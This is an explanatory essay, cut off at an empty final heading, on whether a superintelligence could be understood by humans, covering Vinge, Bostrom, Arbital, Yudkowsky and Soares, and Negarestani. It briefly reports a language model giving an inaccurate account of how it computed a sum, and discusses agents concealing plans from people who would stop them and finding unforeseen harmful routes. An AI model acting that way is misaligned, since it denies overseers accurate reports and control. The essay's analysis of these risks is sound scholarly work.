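# Would a superintelligent system be understandable to humans?

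## What would it mean to fathom a superintelligent system?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually an artificial one, whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase comes from the usual definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. Many writers expect such a mind to be beyond human understanding. Others think the opposite, because they hold that intelligence consists partly in making things intelligible, so a more intelligent system should give clearer reasons for what it does. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about the word "understand", which covers several achievements that can occur separately.

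### Superintelligence and its forms

An earlier definition, from Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. It excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can do, but they are not intellects, and at many tasks they are worse than one brain. (Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

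*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The report fixes a year because human performance improves with better tools. Without a fixed year, humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and giving it the task.

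Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates all three with Einstein. A speed superintelligence would arrive at general relativity within an hour instead of a decade, and a collective one would be a team of Einsteins. Koch illustrates quality with the gap between Einstein and a person with an intellectual disability.

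If a system surpassed humans only in speed, the difficulty would be the amount of thought to follow. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, and nobody could read the whole transcript. But a person could understand any page of it after reading the pages it depended on. A collective of human-level minds would be more familiar, since engineers already understand every part of an airliner between them, though no single engineer knows all the parts.

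Quality superintelligence is different because a single step in its thinking might be one that no person could have taken. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes this form as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. This form clearly raises the question of whether people could follow the thinking at all, but the definition doesn't answer it. Plenty of people can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, though hardly any of them would have found it. The other two forms could lead to the same question, because Bostrom expects each form to be able to bring about the others eventually. A mind that is only faster than ours, for example, might design one that thinks better.

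### Five achievements under one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding "a protean concept in philosophy". Someone who claims to understand a machine could mean any of these:

- predicting what it will do;
- foreseeing the outcome it will bring about, without knowing the steps;
- checking a result it has produced;
- following the reasons for that result;
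- knowing the mechanism, meaning the physical or computational process that produced the result.

Suppose a machine receives the number 8,051 and prints "8,051 = 83 × 97". The problem comes from *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Pomerance, 1996). The mathematician Carl Pomerance was given it in a school contest around 1960, with five minutes to solve it and no calculator. He felt sure there was a clever method and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He then tried dividing by one number after another, but he had started too late and did not solve the problem.

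To predict what a factoring machine will output for 8,051, a person has to factor the number themselves and get 83 and 97 before the machine does. That takes patience, and nobody could do it by hand for a number hundreds of digits long.

Foreseeing the outcome takes far less work. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding any. Anyone who has run such a test on 8,051, and who knows that the machine factors reliably, can be sure that it will print two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 without knowing which two. Writers on AI call this combination Vingean uncertainty when the agent is smarter than the person watching it. The young Pomerance was in a similar position with respect to whoever set the contest, since he was confident that a neat solution existed but could not produce it.

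Checking that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes one multiplication. As Pomerance remarks, when a factoring method produces a factor, "the integers have the last and definitive word", and we can get by without a proof that the method works in general. Someone who does the multiplication is certain that the answer is right without knowing why 8,051 factors that way.

The reason is that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, *a*² − *b*², always factors as (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*), which here gives 83 × 97. Whoever follows this also learns something that the check could not supply, namely where the trick works. Every odd composite number is a difference of two squares, because

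*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)/2)² − ((*x* − *y*)/2)².

The hard part is finding the squares, which is quick only when the two factors are close to the square root of the number. The square root of 8,051 is about 89.7, so the first square to try is 90², and it works. But 8,049 is 3 × 2,683, and half the sum of those factors is 1,343, so the same search has to go from 90 up to 1,343. A person who tries small primes instead finds the factor 3 on the second attempt.

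None of this reveals the mechanism. The machine may have tried primes in order until it reached 83, or it may have searched for squares. If it is a language model, it may have retrieved the answer from an article in its training data and composed the line about 90² and 7² afterwards. The line is an equally good reason in all three cases, because its quality depends on the arithmetic and not on how the machine got the answer.

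A language model's explanation can justify its answer without describing how it reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path computed the sum's rough size while a parallel path computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but isn't the method it had used.

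A mismatch between a system's stated reasons and the process that produced its answer is harmless when the system adds numbers, because a person can check the sum. It matters more when the system recommends a drug or a policy, because a person often cannot test the advice independently and so wants to know whether the stated reasons actually produced it. Following the reasons is different from knowing the mechanism, but the less a person can check, the more following the reasons depends on knowing the mechanism.

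People can use the one word "understand" for explaining, predicting, controlling and diagnosing a subject because a person who can do one of these can usually do the others. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make this point in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, which asks whether AI models themselves understand anything. They argue that inferring the other abilities from one becomes risky with language models. It seems no safer to infer that a person who can explain a model can also predict, control or diagnose it.

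In this report, a system is fathomable if people could follow the reasons for what it concludes or does, given time, tools and a good explanation. Opacity means that people cannot follow a system's reasons or workings.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is converted to a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and it repeats this across enormous amounts of data. A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word-piece that could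 come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of text that works through the problem, before they answer.

Nobody writes down the method such a network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likens training to growing something rather than building it, and notes that researchers therefore typically do not know how their models perform a given task.

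Genewein and colleagues suggest that the most distinctive thing about artificial intelligence may be that people know its full algorithmic description. Developers can read any weight in a system, and they can copy, pause and rerun it. But this access doesn't amount to understanding. Someone with all the weights, a pencil and unlimited patience could work out a model's next word by hand. At one multiplication a second, this would take more than three thousand years for a model that uses a hundred billion weights per word. The person would then have predicted the word exactly, but would know no more about the reasons for it than someone who had read it off the screen.

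Queloz and Beckmann argue that a mathematical description of a model is not enough to understand it. The same description, many multiplications followed by a probability distribution, fits both a model that gives an accurate medical diagnosis and one that gives a ludicrous one. A doctor could not tell from even a complete specification of the calculation alone whether the model was matching surface patterns in medical prose or tracking how the disease works.

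A person needs a higher-level description that groups the weights into parts with known functions. Interpretability, the research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, looks for such descriptions and has found them in small cases. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a one-layer network that had learned clock-style addition, where the count returns to zero after a fixed number. It reports that the final weights were built almost entirely from sines and cosines at five frequencies. In effect, the network turned numbers into angles and added them by rotation. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the matching parts of this trigonometric formula, performance did not suffer and sometimes improved. The researchers had every weight from the start, but the analysis gave them an account of the network short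 enough to keep in mind.

Large models are harder to understand this way. In 2025, people at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Queloz and Beckmann offer one explanation. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, where each day's panel reads the notes left by earlier panels, adds its own, some shrewd and some mistaken, and goes home. The jury reaches a single verdict, but no juror ever grasped the whole case. An accurate account of how such a system reached its answer might have to be long.

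### Who understands, and how completely

In the most cited definition of opacity, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes opacity as an inability, in practice or in principle, to survey or verify the steps from input to output. In both cases, whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to survey it.

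Whoever understands the system could be one person, who must hold the whole chain of reasons in mind. It could be an expert community, whose members each follow a part and rely on colleagues for the rest, as in much of modern mathematics and engineering. Or it could be people with machine help, where one program translates, summarises or checks the work of another. Such help gives people understanding if it enables them to follow the reasons, as a good teacher does, but a program that merely confirms another's output gives them only grounds for trust.

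The obstacles to understanding a system also differ. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military AI, distinguishes users who lack the technical training from experts who have the competence but face too many weights and connections to inspect. It also allows that some systems may be opaque in principle, so that no human can understand them, not even their developers.

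Understanding also comes in degrees, as Baumberger (2019) argues in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, and Humphreys's standard of *all* the relevant elements is strict. A mathematician who knows the plan of a proof but has taken one lemma on trust does not meet it. In the 8,051 example, the outline and the details are practically the same. But with a plan of a million steps, a person might grasp the aim, the main stages and why the obvious alternatives fail, yet never look at most of the steps. Whether that is enough depends on what could be hidden in the unexamined steps.

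### Four rival theses

With those distinctions in place, four positions on a superintelligent system can be stated fairly exactly.

- Opaque in principle: it would reach some conclusions, or take some actions, whose reasons no person or community could ever follow, whatever time, tools and explanations they had.
- Opaque in practice: people could follow any one of its reasons, but the reasons would be so numerous, so fast in coming or so tangled that for most of what the system did nobody would.
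- Understandable with effort: with good explanations and machine help, people could follow the reasons for everything that mattered to them, at a cost worth paying.
- More transparent than human minds are: people could follow its reasons more easily, or more fully, than they can follow one another's.

The claim of opacity in principle would be true if a system reached even one conclusion that nobody could ever follow, even if people could follow everything else. A proof that ran to a billion pages of ordinary steps would not count, because only its length would make it opaque, and that is opacity in practice. The dispute between opacity in practice and understanding with effort is about how much effort understanding would take. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, treats opacity this way, as a trade-off between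 the benefit of an output and the effort of surveying the steps behind it.

All four theses concern reasons, so an argument about one of the other achievements does not settle them. A proof that nobody can predict a smarter system would leave open whether people could follow its reasons afterwards, just as a contestant who could never have predicted "83 × 97" can follow 90² − 7² in a few seconds. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI faces limits of several such kinds, defines unpredictability, unexplainability and incomprehensibility separately.)

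The thesis about human minds is a comparison, so it can be true of a system that is quite hard to follow. The Crooked Timber essay points out that human minds are often opaque to each other, and sometimes to themselves, in the same sense that a computation is. A person who explains a decision may be reconstructing how they made it, much as Claude did with the carried 1, and nobody can read the state of that person's neurons or rerun the decision with one consideration removed.

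## Why have writers on superintelligence expected it to exceed human understanding?

The expectation that humans would not understand a superintelligence owes much to a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, published "Bookworm, Run!" in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence by surgery and a computer link. Vinge thought the important story would be a sequel about the first human to receive such an upgrade, but he never wrote it. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalled that he once tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

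Writers can portray characters somewhat cleverer than themselves. A mystery writer, for example, knows the solution in advance and can spend a week on a reply that the detective gives at once. But nobody can write down a thought they are unable to have. Vinge concluded that anyone forecasting history would face the same difficulty once people had built minds greater than their own.

### The singularity and its critics

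Vernor Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the singularity. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said he first used the word at a conference panel in 1982. Earlier inventions, he said, had consequences that nobody expected but that people could understand once they happened. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge expected a superhuman intellect to put us in the goldfish's position.

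*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, popularized the idea that superintelligence would exceed human understanding. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Vinge added that people's models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which he found hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Vinge's two categories correspond roughly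 to Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence.

Vinge's essay offers no proof that such a mind would be beyond human understanding. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the first one appeared. He also told Lightspeed that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but not to people who had amplified their own intelligence along the way.

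In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. They most often disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Bostrom, one of the 13, objected that this was a very strong claim, because it meant that people could not know much about a world with superintelligence, however hard they tried, and so would have no reason to steer towards a good version of it. He thought people could predict some things, such as that a superintelligence would expand into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and could learn a lot about its behaviour from the values its makers gave it.

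Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible. In this picture, a superhuman mind coordinates vast amounts of information unconsciously, while the part that makes the decisions is not much deeper than a person. Such a mind would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. It might still be hard to follow, since people with good intuition often can't explain it.

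### Vinge's principle

Vinge relied on analogies, but later writers gave an argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the risks of advanced AI, listed Vinge's view as one of three schools of thought about the singularity (Yudkowsky 2007). He named it the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* sums up the argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be superintelligent, which no human is.

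Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI safety, calls this Vinge's principle and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

1. Suppose that a person could predict, in every position, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. That person could sit down at a chessboard and make the predicted moves.
3. They would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
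4. They do not play that well, so they cannot make the predictions.

The argument is valid but limited. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to people without machine help and to tasks too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the best moves can predict a perfect opponent quite well. The argument also rules out only complete prediction, since even a beginner can foresee many of Deep Blue's recaptures.

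A reader of that article objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov's essay in The New York Review of Books. At one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The objection doesn't refute the principle, because someone who spent a thousand years on each move this way would also play as well as Deep Blue. But the example shows that the principle implies little about the quality of a machine's thinking, since a machine can be unpredictable merely because it does many simple things quickly.

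The argument does not apply to understanding a move after the machine has made it. Failing to factor 8,051 does not stop a person from following the solution. Similarly, someone who could follow the reasons for all of Deep Blue's moves might still play badly, because in a game they would have to find each move themselves.

Vinge's principle does rule out understanding everything that a machine's play depends on well enough to apply it at the board. People can reuse what they learn from an explanation. For example, anyone who has grasped the trick with 8,051 can also factor 8,099, which is 90² − 1², or 89 × 91. People who understood the machine's play that fully could therefore predict its moves. So as long as the machine plays better than they do, there must be something about its play that they have not learned or cannot calculate in time. They might still be able to follow any particular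 move they chose to study.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win and that it would beat most people. This is another example of Vingean uncertainty, which Arbital describes as people becoming less confident about a program's exact actions, and more confident about the final outcome, as the program gets smarter.

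In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction, he cannot say whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident that it will arrive at the airport. He can be confident of this before he gets into the car, and without knowing where in the city they start.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that this confidence does not come from a rough idea of the individual steps. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its own moves at random, using the probabilities the observer would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If the observer gives Deep Blue a 3% chance of moving a certain knight, RandomBlue moves that knight 3% of the time. In any given position, the observer has the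 same expectations about both players' next move, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

The reason becomes clear when either player makes a surprising move. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if its search has given *z* a higher expected value (EU) than every alternative:

EU(*z*) > EU(*y*) for every other legal move *y*.

Suppose the observer gave *z* a 1% probability of being Deep Blue's move. If Deep Blue plays *z*, the observer learns that Deep Blue rated it above every other move, so *z* is probably much better than it looked, and they now expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays *z*, the observer learns nothing about the position, because RandomBlue picked the move at random using only the observer's own list of probabilities. The move is probably as bad as they thought, and they expect to win sooner.

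Suppose, for illustration, that at every turn the observer gives a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders but might not be. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one such move, and most of the ones it plays will be real blunders. Deep Blue also plays such moves occasionally, but only when its search rates them best.

An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from Deep Blue's choice of move, because the rules of chess determine which moves lead to a win and such an observer could work out the consequences of every move. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Their example is Stockfish, a current chess program far stronger than any person. A better player knows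 more about the games that the rules allow, so a surprising move from such a player gives an observer new information about those games.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether any of this has to do with intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, though everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" Another reader had a good reply. An observer can work out from the probabilities for each bounce that the ball will reach the bottom, but can't work out from the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves that he will win. A "RandomPinball" that picked each bounce at random, using the observer's probabilities, would still end up in the hole.

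A third reader's example, a thermostat, is harder to dismiss. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. If the heater switched on at random, with the probabilities this person would assign, the room would not stay at 20°C. The thermostat resembles Deep Blue in this respect, although it is not intelligent and engineers know exactly how it works. So a person can understand a mechanism completely and still be able to predict only its result, not its steps.

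This kind of prediction requires knowing the goal. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. Deep Blue's programmers could similarly examine how the program searched through possible games and conclude, with good reason, that it was searching for wins, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes. Nobody writes a goal into a language model in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a smarter AI will more predictably reach "whatever destination" it is steering toward, which is little help to people who don't know the destination. They might still recognise some of the means. In an Arbital example, explorers who find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that the cables carry power efficiently without having any idea what the power is for.

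### The air conditioner

Vinge's principle leaves open how large the surprises will be. A person who can't predict a chess program's next move still knows it will be one of a few dozen legal moves, but outside games nobody has a list of the options. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold its possibilities in their minds, so that it may do something nobody had considered. Even a program that is worse than humans overall can be uncontainable, because it can surprise them by searching among options that humans handle badly.

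How far a superintelligence would exceed human understanding depends on the domain. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game, as long as it is limited to moves on the board. But every game takes place in the real world, where there are far more options. Arbital gives the example of a player that gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

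Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because the agent knows facts that people don't and can use them to form plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to run cold river water over the surfaces of a room, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

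The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the people of the 11th century see the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". If somebody ran the machine, they could feel the cold air and check that it worked. If somebody explained it, they could probably follow, because they already knew that a wet cloth cools the skin as it dries. An air conditioner uses the same effect, since a liquid takes up heat indoors as it evaporates. They would still need to learn that squeezing the vapour makes it hot, and that it then gives off heat outdoors and turns back into a liquid. A teacher with a hand pump could demonstrate some of this in an afternoon.

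People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, so the example shows a difference in knowledge rather than in the ability to understand. They are like Mark Twain in Vinge's comparison, rather than the goldfish. To argue that a superintelligence would be impossible for humans to understand even in principle, writers need a case where explanation would fail, and they usually turn to comparisons with other animals, such as chimpanzees and ants.

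Teaching could still take a long time. Explaining an air conditioner takes a handful of new facts, but a superintelligence might base a plan on thousands of discoveries that people had not made. The plan might be finished before they had learned them, which would make it opaque in practice. The system would also have to be willing to teach. Arbital's articles are about AI safety, and an agent has no incentive to explain a plan that people would want to stop.

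This concern with safety is why writers on superintelligence focus so much on prediction. The builders of a powerful system have to decide whether to run it before they have seen what it does, and an explanation afterwards may be too late. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes the same point on a larger scale by asking how well people in the 10th century could have predicted the upper limits of 20th-century technology. They would presumably have done very badly, even though they could have learned how a bicycle works.

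### What can people know about smarter minds?

Several writers in this tradition think people can know some things about a superintelligence, despite their reputation for holding that people can know nothing about it. Arbital's article on Vingean uncertainty explicitly rejects the view that nothing can be known, and LessWrong's page on the event horizon thesis notes that the argument from prediction "does not rule out all predictions". Even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book argues that building a superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone, think that people could come to understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also part of the book's online material, gives four reasons. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, and appeals to impossibility results in mathematics.

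People have often declared a mystery permanent shortly before science solved it. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biology was returning to "a vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This is a reason for caution about such declarations, but the historical record is biased against them, because a claim that nobody will ever understand something can be proven false but never confirmed.

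Their second reason is that intelligence has regularities. Much the same genes that produced brains for chipping handaxes also produced the brains that invented nuclear reactors, so some general pattern must work for both. If each task had needed its own specialised brain area, as hive-building does in bees, one might have suspected that no general principles existed.

The third reason concerns human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think a level of description is missing between single neurons and everyday talk about motives. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain, so there is structure nobody has yet made explicit. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words again and again, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it.

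Finally, they point to progress researchers have already made. Computer scientists have given precise answers to questions that once sounded hopelessly philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Deep Blue is another of their examples. It was superhuman at chess, yet programmers wrote its code by hand, and people can inspect any part of it and see what it contributes to the whole.

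Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident that present language models can be understood. The machinery behind one behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network, so there may be no short and complete description of it. They think ChatGPT could remain hard to understand even after decades of study. In their view, this kind of AI is messy, but intelligence doesn't have to be. They conclude that nobody should try to turn such a system into a superintelligence, but that a mature science of intelligence might one day make it possible to build one safely.

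Their case is mainly about how intelligence works. It gives less support to the claim that people could follow a superintelligent system's reasons for a particular conclusion. For example, Deep Blue's programmers understood every principle in its code, but a three-minute search covered some 36 billion positions, too many for anyone to read through to see why one move ranked above another. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar limit in their comparison with a burning log. Scientists know what fire is and why it burns, but they may never be able to say which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float off to the west.

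## Must an intelligent system be intelligible?

Vinge's principle leaves open whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasons once it had given them. Some philosophers think they could, because nothing counts as a general intelligence unless it has reasons for its judgements and can defend them. On this view, a superintelligence whose reasons nobody could follow would be a contradiction.

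The fullest version of this view is in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), by Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher who trained as a systems engineer. Moynihan (2019) reviews the book in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* and identifies the "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible" as its core axiom. Both writers use difficult terms, most of which can be explained plainly. "Geist", Hegel's word for spirit or mind, means roughly a community of thinkers who hold one another to standards and can revise them. "Sapience" is the ability to use concepts and give reasons, while "sentience" is only the ability to sense things and respond. "Normative" means concerning how a judgement or an action ought to be.

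### From mistakes to reasons

Without that vocabulary, the argument has five steps.

1. To think about a world is to be able to be wrong about it.
2. Being wrong presupposes a standard that says what would have been right.
3. Such standards exist only where agents give reasons and demand them from one another.
4. So a general intelligence must be able to answer for its judgements.
5. So a more intelligent system can answer for more of its judgements, and answer better.

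Suppose a thermostat's sensor sticks at 25°C while the room cools to 15°C. An engineer would call the reading wrong, but the thermostat cannot treat it as wrong, so it keeps the heating off. A person who believes the room is warm may notice that they are shivering and change their mind. To do so, they need the idea that the room has a temperature regardless of what they believe. Negarestani and Moynihan follow Kant in thinking that a creature without this idea only reacts to its surroundings and has no beliefs about them.

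A mistake is a gap between what somebody judged and what they should have judged. Moynihan argues that facts about what people actually do, however many, cannot establish what they should do. In an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, followed by 1,004 and 1,008. Everything up to 1,000 fits the rule "add two", but it fits "add two up to 1,000 and four after that" equally well. So the pupil's record doesn't show that 1,004 is a mistake. It is a mistake because the rule already covered numbers the pupil hadn't reached, including numbers nobody will ever write down. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a related point about perception. A sensation of red is an event, and an event alone does not justify anyone in believing that something red is in front of them.

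Negarestani argues that such standards need more than one agent. He develops the point with an imaginary robot called Kanzi, named after a bonobo that learned an artificial language. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019) recounts how Kanzi at first only senses a fuzzy grey shape (a monkey) approaching a black one. Two adult machines, Sue and Matata, teach it to attach sounds to what it senses, and sometimes they contradict it. Kanzi learns from their differing reports that things may not be as they seem from where it stands.

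Kanzi also has to learn what its words commit it to. If it says something is red, it must accept that the thing is coloured and deny that it is green. If Sue points out that there is blue mixed in, Kanzi has to withdraw "red", say "purple" and accept what follows from that. Negarestani takes this account of meaning from Robert Brandom, a philosopher who built on Sellars's work. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things just as reliably, but it wouldn't be claiming anything, because it wouldn't know that "red" rules out "green" and couldn't give a reason for saying "red".

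The last two steps extend this to a mind that can judge anything that comes up. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation from the book's launch, Negarestani and Mackay discuss three kinds of intelligibility that such a mind is answerable to: what is the case, what to do, and what is worth valuing. To become more intelligent, the mind would have to get better at finding and repairing its mistakes, including mistakes in its own standards. More speed or memory alone would not be enough. In an earlier e-flux essay, *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani identifies the autonomy of reason with "its power to revise".

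The first two steps are hard to reject, but the third is open to doubt. A castaway who keeps a calendar can find a mistake in last week's entries without help. Some programs also correct themselves using feedback from the world. According to predictive processing, a theory of the brain, perception consists largely of guessing the next sensory input and reducing the error. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's book, grants that this theory gives a convincing account of perception, with experimental support. Negarestani replies that prediction isn't explanation. A system that only reduces its errors can't assess whether it is predicting the right thing. But this shows only that a thinker must be able to criticise its own standards, which the castaway can do alone. The review also lists, among the book's open questions, how normative judgements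 emerge.

A weaker version of the third step seems easier to defend, namely that a general intelligence needs reasons that some critic could follow, even if the only critic is the same system at a later time.

The word "intelligible" is also ambiguous. When Negarestani links intelligence to the intelligible, he mostly means that an intelligent being makes the *world* intelligible to itself. That doesn't make the being easy to understand, just as a brilliant physicist may give unclear lectures. The argument gets from understanding the world to being understandable only through the demand that thinkers answer for their judgements.

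Even then, it covers only reasons, not mechanisms. Negarestani calls it a category mistake to think that describing the physical process behind a thought tells us what the thought is. A machine could be excellent at giving and asking for reasons and still misdescribe how it reached its answers, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1.

### Intelligence without argument

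Negarestani was once influenced by Nick Land, a British philosopher who expects capitalism to produce an artificial intelligence entirely beyond human comprehension. Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* never names Land, but Le thinks Land is its chief target. Le counts ten objections to Land in the book and answers them using a draft about Bitcoin that Land was publishing on his blog.

Bitcoin has to prevent people from spending the same coin twice. A bank would do this by keeping accounts and settling disputes. Bitcoin instead uses a public ledger, copied across many computers, and a set of automatic rules for adding to it. Land concludes that the ledger separates true transactions from false ones without debate. Le quotes him praising mechanical calculation because it "excludes all discretion". If Land is right, giving and demanding reasons is only one way to tell truth from error,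 and perhaps not the best.

Bitcoin is a poor example, though. Its ledger settles one narrow question by rules that people wrote, and people have had to step in when the rules failed. In August 2010 a bug allowed somebody to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the total was never supposed to exceed 21 million. Developers released corrected software within hours, and the network moved to a version of the ledger without that transaction. They stepped in because the ledger was wrong, even though the software had accepted the transaction. Bitcoin is also easier to understand than most machines, since anyone can read its code.

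Neural networks are a better example for Le, because their complicated behaviour comes from many simple units without any explicit rules. But the most general systems so far are language models, which learned from an enormous record of people giving one another reasons. A network that learns chess purely by playing against itself would be a better example for Land, because it never exchanges reasons with anyone, but it can only play chess.

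Negarestani ranks "intelligent behaviours", such as solving a maze, below mind, and mind below intelligence proper. So if a machine outperformed people at everything but couldn't give reasons, he could decline to call it intelligent. That would protect the thesis, but only by making it true by definition. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and if a machine met his definition, refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't help the people who had to live with it understand it.

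Land thinks that machines can do without human reasoning, but Chukhrov, who attacks Negarestani from the opposite side, doubts that machines can reason at all. Chukhrov's *The philosophical disability of reason* (Radical Philosophy, 2020) criticizes an earlier essay in which Negarestani argued that a machine could in principle do everything that a human mind does. Chukhrov relies on Evald Ilyenkov, a Soviet philosopher who wrote against the cyberneticians of the 1960s and 70s. In one of Ilyenkov's satires, machines that can't cope with contradictions set up a "Black Box" to make the contradictions disappear, and end up cutting off their inventor's head and replacing it with a memory device. Human thought, on this view, advances by working through contradictions.

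If Chukhrov is right, a machine has a mechanism but no reasons, so it contains no reasoning for humans to follow. But the claim about contradictions has become less convincing. A program can represent two conflicting statements without its own workings being in conflict, and language models routinely discuss paradoxes without breaking down.

Chukhrov's other main point is closer to Negarestani's view than the article suggests. When Alexander Suvorov, a deafblind student of psychology, was asked how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, he replied that deafblind people "see and hear by the eyes of all our friends". Ilyenkov took this to show that thinking happens between people rather than inside one brain. Chukhrov concludes that building artificial thought would require building a whole civilisation of machines, completely independent of the human one, in which the machines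 would reason only with each other.

### Awe and obscurity

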